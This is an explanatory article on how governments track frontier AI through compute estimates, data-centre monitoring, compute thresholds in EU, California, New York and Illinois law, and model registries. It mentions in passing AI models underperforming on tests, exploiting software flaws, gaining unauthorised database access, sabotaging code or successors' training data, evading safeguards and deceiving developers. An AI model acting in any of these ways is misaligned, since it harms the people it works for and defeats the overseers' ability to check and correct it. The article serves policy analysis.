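# Tracking Frontier AI: Registries, Compute Monitoring, Licensing and the Spread of Models

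## What governments are trying to track

Frontier AI tracking is the effort to record which organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence models, what the models can do, and who ends up with copies. It draws on company registers, reporting laws, export licences, satellite pictures of data centres, and technical tests on chips and models. In an early statement of the idea, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that states should measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic, because convening experts now and then was too slow. Most of what they proposed to watch was public, including research papers, scores on standard tests, and products that any customer could buy. They expressly did not ask for access to company secrets. Five years later, developers often use their most capable systems internally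 before anyone outside can try them, so public sources cover much less of what a government would want to know.

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising research. Inside the model, layers of simple processing nodes pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are the model's weights. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run, copy and alter the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep this file private and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download.

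Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps. Each step, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute. A run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Several laws attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so the models that qualify change as capabilities improve. Legal definitions vary.

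### The life of a model

Frontier models depend on high-end AI chips, virtually all of which come from a small number of factories (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The manufacturers know who their direct customers are, but outsiders have to work it out from indirect evidence. Nvidia, the largest supplier, has told investors that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, combines such statements with analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending figures. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power it could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are estimates because exact sales figures are often secret, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* noted in January 2026.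 (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Smuggled chips may leave no formal record.

The chips go into data centres, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 96 of them through satellite images and building permits. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1,037 megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city. Together, the 96 sites have a capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. An outsider can therefore learn where a data centre is, who owns it and roughly how much computing it holds. It is harder to find out who uses the computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owns its chips but does not publish how it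 divides them between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and everything else, so the estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

The next thing to track is the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result with selected examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. Satellite pictures don't show these stages, or even whether a company's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company may do both. OpenAI, for example, split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. The developer knows the data, the training compute and the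 test results along the way. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows less, but it does know how many chips its customer has rented and for how long, so the developer isn't the only source of information.

Training produces a file, which leaves little physical trace. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few. There is also never just one copy, because developers spread a model across many chips during training and save intermediate versions. A developer that promised to delete a dangerous model would have no accepted way to prove that it had done so.

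A developer's staff usually use a model before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees used its Mythos model widely late in its development. Outsiders see almost nothing of this internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a public release, unlike internal use, produces user complaints, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use may also involve versions without the usual safeguards, which comply with any request and have access to the company's own code. Companies also use these systems to build their successors, so a regulator who waits for a model's release acts only after it has helped to shape the next one. In October 2026 the group Americans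 for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure rule for this use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Developers can release a model to varying degrees. They may offer it only through their own app, let other companies' software send it requests, or let customers adapt it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In all these cases outsiders can test the model's behaviour, and the developer can still correct the model, watch for abuse or withdraw it. Publishing the weights gives researchers far more to examine, and it is irreversible. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and post them elsewhere.

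Once a model can be downloaded, people train it further for a new language or profession, merge it with other models, compress it, or strip out its safeguards. Each result is a derived model, and nobody holds a complete list of them. Hosting sites know what users upload, and users know what they changed, but changes made on private machines leave no public trace. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions techniques for inferring which models a model was derived from, but adds that mapping open-weight models thoroughly would take large-scale projects. Developers can also transfer abilities without copying the model file, by training a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation.

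### Three questions

A tracking system has to establish who is building frontier models, what each model can do, and where the copies are. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly complained that the public could not tell who was building more powerful models or who would get access to them, and that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose.

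The developers of leading models are now fairly easy to identify, at least in the United States. Few organisations can train such a model from scratch, because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs hardware on the scale of the sites above. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power in use cover just five developers, all part of the American industry: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The same methods are less informative about Chinese laboratories or a state programme that its government wants to conceal.

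It is harder to track what a model can do, but this concerns the same few firms. They have the model, the test results and staff who have worked with it for months. Even they do not fully know what it can do, because existing tests do not reliably find dangerous abilities before release, and a model may perform worse in a test than it does elsewhere. A government with full access would face the same uncertainty. Without access, it knows less than the company and has to rely on the company to tell it how much it is missing.

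Copies of a model are harder to track than its builders. A copy is a file of about a terabyte, and it needs no factory, building permit or city-sized electricity supply. Barnett concludes that governments should control training and not count on containing a dangerous model afterwards. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about how states could keep the option of halting AI development, an aim many governments do not share. The difficulty of tracking copies does not depend on that aim, since a state that only wants to know which criminals are running a given model also has to find a file of that size.

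### Reasons to know, and reasons for caution

Misuse is the most familiar reason for tracking frontier AI. A system that writes working software can also help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers may help somebody plan an attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's frontier AI law, notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Accidents inside a company are another reason. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model used for AI research could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

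Governments also want to track foreign developers and customers for national security reasons. They want to know how close their rivals are, and whether models made at home are reaching people whom their export rules exclude. Barnett adds that unless officials have some view of development, a company could train and release a very dangerous model before they knew it existed.

Governments also want evidence for laws they have not yet written. AI changes faster than legislation, so a rule passed early may be useless or harmful, while one passed late may come after the damage. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present California's law partly as a way to deal with this problem, since it makes companies produce information that lawmakers will need for later rules. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, without such information, officials would be taken by surprise and legislate in a hurry,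 while private bodies would fill the information gap to suit commercial interests. The prediction about private bodies has only partly come true. Much of the public knowledge about chips and data centres comes from a private body, Epoch AI, but it is a research group that gives its data away.

Developers worry, with reason, about trade secrets. If a company disclosed how much computing it devotes to internal models, competitors might learn of a new training run long before the release and speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying the disclosure of some facts and giving sensitive details only to regulators or auditors. They concede that no such arrangement protects a company from a regulator that dislikes what it finds.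 A central store of secrets also attracts spies, which is why Hadfield and colleagues wanted the registry to be highly secure and to exclude weights and training data.

The cost to developers looks modest by comparison. Realistic tests of a model's research ability need a lot of computing and careful set-up, but the leading companies already run them for each major release. Charnock and colleagues would ask for new results only at major internal updates or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. A government would have to pay for people who can interpret the results.

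The worry about state power is different because confidentiality does nothing to relieve it. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain approval before foreign nationals used two of its models, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described concern among developers and their customers about how far the government would go. Hadfield and colleagues, by contrast, think it undemocratic that only company executives, who answer to shareholders, can see what is coming. Both concerns are reasonable, and what officials are able to see is a separate question from what they may do.

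### Being told, checking and deciding

Tracking tools differ in how far they let a government go. A registry gives the government information that developers report. Hadfield and colleagues proposed one in which developers would confidentially report each large model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. They compared it to existing registers of securities dealers and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A registry is weak because it depends on honest reporting. Proponents reply that a duty to register exposes developers who evade it, but this works only if the government has another way to detect them.

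Monitoring means checking on developers with evidence that does not depend on their word. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see the plant's data in real time. California's law combines a duty to disclose with powers to verify, under the slogan "trust but verify". A government can also monitor developers without having the power to stop them. For example, a federal executive order in 2026 called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

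Under a licensing system, a developer needs government approval before it can train, release or export a model, or give certain people access to it. Lawyers and hospitals already work under licences.

In practice these tools overlap. Hadfield and colleagues kept their registry separate from licensing, but they would also have made it illegal to use an unregistered model and let the government remove a developer from the registry for deceptive entries, which comes close to a power to forbid. The tools also depend on one another. Kwon and Casper examined a federal bill that would let officials demand a developer's code, data and weights, but officials could use this inspection power only against companies they already knew to investigate.

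## Which models count: training compute and other thresholds

A law about frontier AI needs a rule for deciding which models it covers, and the rule has to work before anyone knows what a new model can do. Most legislators have chosen training compute. Developers plan it in advance because the chips for a large run are expensive, and they can state it as a single number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the two ways to calculate that number.

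### Calculating training compute

One method starts from the design of the model. A model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies by every one of its weights (also called parameters) and adds up the results, which makes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

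C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, makes a convenient example because its developer, Meta, published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. When Erben and colleagues included it, the total for Llama rose to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should include only those parameters for such models.

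The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach 20% to 60% of their peak. If we assume 40% and a run of 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, the result is

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

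The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Halving the precision from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, so a regulator who assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it reveals less about a model's design and a cloud company can confirm parts of it. But it gives one total for everything the chips did, so it is of little use if a law counts only some kinds of work. They would have developers report figures from both methods so that officials could look into any large gap.

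Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the European Union's threshold but well under California's. Meta would have had to run the same chips for about six months to reach California's threshold.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Officials can exempt a model above the line or add one below it | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
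| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue figure | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue figure | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

The EU's AI Act targets models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among them. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these duties apply to every such model deployed in the EU unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

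California's law applies to developers. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model with 10^26 FLOP. It then has to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If its revenue in the previous calendar year was above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

Illinois copied most of this in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't apply to large developers until January 2028.

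Law firms disagree about whether New York's definition differs from those of the other two states. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), New York also requires that a model cost more than $100 million in computing, while Latham & Watkins describes the definitions in all three states as materially identical. The difference hardly matters for now. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, so a model just over the threshold would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If computing gets much cheaper, a cost test would start to exempt models that the compute test covers.

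The federal government has no public compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order was the first measure anywhere to set one, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. Under the voluntary scheme in Trump's 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

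### What goes into the total

Everyone counts the compute used in pre-training. The later stages used to take so little compute that counting them made little difference. That changed with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this and other post-training.

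Both the European and the American rules count compute used beyond the original training run. The AI Act's explanatory text covers all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore cross the state's threshold if its developer later used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

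The AI Act's explanatory text says that the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, counts. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, since a developer can reuse the same data for many models and an auditor can't reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. The amount can be large. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, although that is an extreme case.

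Developers also want to exclude some computation from the count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends ignoring experimental versions that a developer discards and calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory. Every other operation would count equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues would also exclude discarded experiments, because that work doesn't change the final model's weights. This ties the count to one model, but a company could then use far more compute on research than on the final training run without changing its legal position.

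Combined models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because they think joining models mostly brings together abilities the components already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if anyone did.

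Models modified by other people need a separate rule, because thousands of people adapt open-weight models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines proposed, as a rule of thumb, that whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the EU threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model under the bill.

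Ordinary modifications use far less compute than either figure. Tülu 405B is a version of Llama that its makers improved partly by training it on preferred answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A rule based on compute spares small companies from duties they could hardly meet, but it will also miss important changes that take little compute, such as the removal of safeguards.

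### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could not rule out another 22. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Most of these figures are estimates, and some are little better than guesses. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For entries labelled speculative in its wider database, it allows for errors of up to a factor of 30 in either direction. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but the reasoning behind the entry gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider can't say whether the model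 is above California's threshold.

Two forecasts from 2025 predicted rapid growth in the number of frontier models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how much computing would be available for AI, assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of all training compute. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts fell within their 90% ranges every time. This is only partly reassuring, because they had also used data from those years to build the method.

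| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast figures are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The other forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gave similar numbers, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80 models.

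The number of models above 10^26 seems to have grown more slowly than that. In mid-2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold. That isn't an exact count, but if it is roughly right, the total would have had to rise quickly to reach even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of the year. One reason could be that developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article that draws on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it, because the company was short of chips and got more improvement for its money from extra training in reasoning.

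Secrecy probably explains some of the gap too. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that the compute used for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year, which would mean a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP one year after Grok 4. It seems more likely that companies have stopped publishing the figures than that no run has exceeded Grok 4's, so public counts are best read as minimums.

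A fixed threshold covers more models every year, even if the exact number is uncertain. Erben and colleagues thought the European threshold already covered too many, including older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They worried about staffing, because each model needs expert assessment and a regulator has a limited number of experts.

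Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 15 new models a year through 2028, although their 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A roughly constant number would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether a planned model would qualify. Officials also wouldn't know where the threshold was if the largest run were secret, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.

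However, a given ability takes less compute to produce each year, so a regulator who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would have to lower the threshold and regulate many more models. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models or every model that can do a particular dangerous thing.

### Is compute a good measure of capability?

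The case for compute thresholds rests on the well-established finding that models trained with more compute make fewer errors when they predict text. The improvement is regular enough to forecast. These models also tend to do better on practical tasks, though less predictably. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so a single total reflected most of what a developer had done to train a model.

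In 2025 writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that this measure was becoming unreliable, because some kinds of training improve a model far more than others for the same compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training that took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Some of the improvement came from having the model generate longer reasoning before it answered. The writers estimated that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing, yet a law that adds the two kinds of training together counts them equally.

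They also objected that a model can benefit from compute outside its own training run. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, most rules count only the smaller model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and needed about 3% as much compute to train. Developers also train separate models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and that compute usually isn't counted either.

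Their remaining objection was that a model can do more after training if it has a web browser, a programming environment or more time to think, and none of this changes its training compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gets much of its ability from the tools around the model.

These are good objections to using compute as a score, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, treats a threshold as a filter. The filter picks out models for closer examination, and later tests are used to judge whether they are dangerous. Compute suits this purpose because it is cheap to measure and objective, and a threshold based on it can leave out small companies and universities. It is also known early. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run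 begins, when its abilities can't yet be tested.

The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers accept much of this. They expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models developed with the most compute. They think thresholds are useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but doubt they will stay useful if the compute that laws count becomes a smaller share of what makes models capable.

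A compute threshold that catches too many models is less harmful than one that misses a dangerous model, because officials can examine the harmless ones and let them go. Small reasoning models show how a threshold could miss a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, note that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in the same subjects. OpenAI was also building some of the largest models in the world at the time, which suggests that training compute is more useful for identifying the companies that matter than for ranking their models.

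### Triggers based on capability, revenue or the developer

Lawmakers could instead regulate models according to what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer this in principle, and regards compute as a stopgap until tests improve. But a legal trigger has to be clear before an investigation starts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangerous abilities may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to detect. A trigger based on abilities would also give developers a reason not to test for dangerous ones, since without a test result they would not fall under the law.

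Revenue is much easier to establish, because companies already keep accounts. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and they count the revenue of affiliated companies so that a developer can't escape by splitting itself up. But revenue measures past sales, so a new laboratory could spend billions of dollars from investors on a frontier model before selling anything and still not face those duties.

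Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on spending instead. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Those firms change more slowly than their models do, so lawmakers would need to update the threshold less often.

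Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about risks that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, hire a saboteur, or run together hundreds of small models that would each be harmless alone. Rules for individual models would miss these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread. Drug regulators, by contrast, can work product by product because a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory.

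A spending trigger has its own problems. The law would have to define which research counts, and the paper's sample wording refers to models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". That brings back some of the argument about capability that the trigger was meant to avoid. Companies could also dispute which salaries, chips and experiments belong in the total, much as they can dispute which FLOP to count.

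Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss mixed designs, in which a company comes under the law because of one of its models but its duties cover its wider conduct. California's law, passed later in 2025, partly fits this description. One large training run makes a company a frontier developer, its revenue determines how heavy its duties are, and the whistleblower rules protect staff who report that its activities pose a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But the safety framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could still fall outside it.

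None of these size-based triggers would cover a company that built a dangerous model cheaply and earned little from it. The European Commission could still act, because the AI Act lets it designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities, but officials would first have to know the model existed.

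## Registries and reporting duties

Regulators in other industries require companies to register before they sell or handle something risky. Factories that supply food to American consumers give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their name, address and product categories. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year, and supply data on its hazards. American laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens tell a federal programme which ones they hold, who has access and how they keep them secure, and inspectors check the answers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses these comparisons to argue that governments know unusually little about frontier AI for an industry with such a large effect on the economy.

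### Two registry designs

Hadfield and colleagues set out the basic form of a registry in 2023, with confidential entries and a ban on using unregistered models. The threshold for registration would have been slightly above the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, so the registry would have started with few entries or none. In the United States, an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could have run it, at first under existing laws on export controls and sensitive information. The proposal did not specify when a developer would have to file, how often it would have to update its entry or how large any fine would be.

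The 2024 design, which Hadfield wrote with three co-authors in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, fills in most of these details. Developers would register a model before making it available to the public as a download or through an internet service. Other industries often require registration earlier. Drugs are registered before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture and nuclear plants at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues wanted AI developers to register earlier eventually, but they expected early entries to be unreliable because developers don't know a model's final compute or capabilities while they are still training it. Early registration would also cover many experimental models that are never released.

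An entry would list the company's legal name, address and emergency contacts, and the name, status and release date of each version of the model. It would also include the model's size, the compute used for each stage of training, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. The developer would outline the architecture and describe the hardware, the security around the weights, the results of its own tests and how it monitors the model after release. It would also state which parts of the model, if any, it had published. Officials would learn who built a model and roughly how capable it was, but not where its copies were.

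Developers release so many versions of their models that a full registry entry for each would overburden both them and the registry's staff. McKernon and colleagues propose a solution borrowed from the FDA, which lets a company register one medicine in several strengths as a single product. A developer would group similar models into a family and describe only the most capable member in full. A new member would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a version that took 2.2 × 10^26 would need only a name in the registry, while one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry. Any rule that applied to one member would apply to the whole family, which would discourage developers from grouping all their models into one family.

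The 20% rule works well for size and compute, which are easy to measure, but less well for abilities. Small reasoning models can outperform larger ones, and McKernon and colleagues concede that there are no reliable tests yet for the most dangerous abilities. The registry could therefore record only the name of an important new model.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could check only whether a given model was registered. REACH similarly makes a chemical's hazard classification public but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential.

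McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through developers' customers. A phone maker or search company that wanted to use a frontier model would have to check that the model was on the registry, or pay a fine. Large customers would then demand proof from developers, so the government would need fewer inspectors. Similar rules already require banks to check who their customers are, and American pharmacies to check that a prescription for a controlled drug came from a licensed practitioner.

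A developer that failed to register would also pay a fine, either a share of its annual turnover or a fixed daily sum. McKernon and colleagues support a turnover-based fine by citing Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009 and Meta's €1.2 billion penalty in 2023, about 4.6% and 2% of turnover. But Pfizer paid for promoting medicines for unapproved uses and Meta for unlawfully transferring personal data, not for failing to register. Their example of the British register of overseas entities is a closer comparison, because companies can face a daily penalty until they comply. New York has chosen a penalty of this kind.

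### The federal reporting rule of 2023

The United States came closest to a national registry with President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models above the order's compute threshold had to report current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who owned and held the resulting weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Because the order covered planned training, officials could have learned about a model before it existed, even if the developer never meant to release it.

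In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make these reports quarterly. Each report would have covered the past quarter's activities and the developer's plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this schedule would put constant pressure on laboratories and add little information about safety, so they recommended two updates a year. Their argument is stronger for finished models, whose details change slowly, than for training plans, which can change within weeks.

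The department never finalized the rule, and the federal duty to report ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No existing model had met the order's main threshold when McKernon and colleagues published their design in September 2024, so the episode produced almost no evidence about how well such reports work.

### Notification in the European Union

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. It must include information showing that the model meets the test, and the developer can attach arguments that the model still poses no systemic risk. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has reported, it can designate it as posing systemic risk.

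The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version. The list would help outsiders, who otherwise have to guess from estimates of training compute which models the rules cover. It is separate from the Act's database of high-risk AI systems, which covers uses such as policing and education. McKernon and colleagues describe that database as mainly a contact directory.

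Most of the detailed reporting comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety and security. A company that declines, as Meta has, must show by other means that it complies and may receive more requests for information.

Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The deadlines, as Kodama and Chen set out, are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the problem continues, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

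### California, New York and Illinois

Under SB 53, California relies on published documents and incident reports instead of a registry. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights. Kodama and Chen point out that these promises are legally binding and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks one.

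Every frontier developer in California must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law covers four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

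New York's law was broader at first. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

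Lawyers and researchers disagree about how similar the two laws now are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical, whereas Kodama and Chen wrote that New York's must be more detailed. The frameworks cover largely the same topics, but a developer must describe how it "approaches" them in California and "in detail" how it "handles" them in New York. A court may eventually have to decide whether the difference in wording matters.

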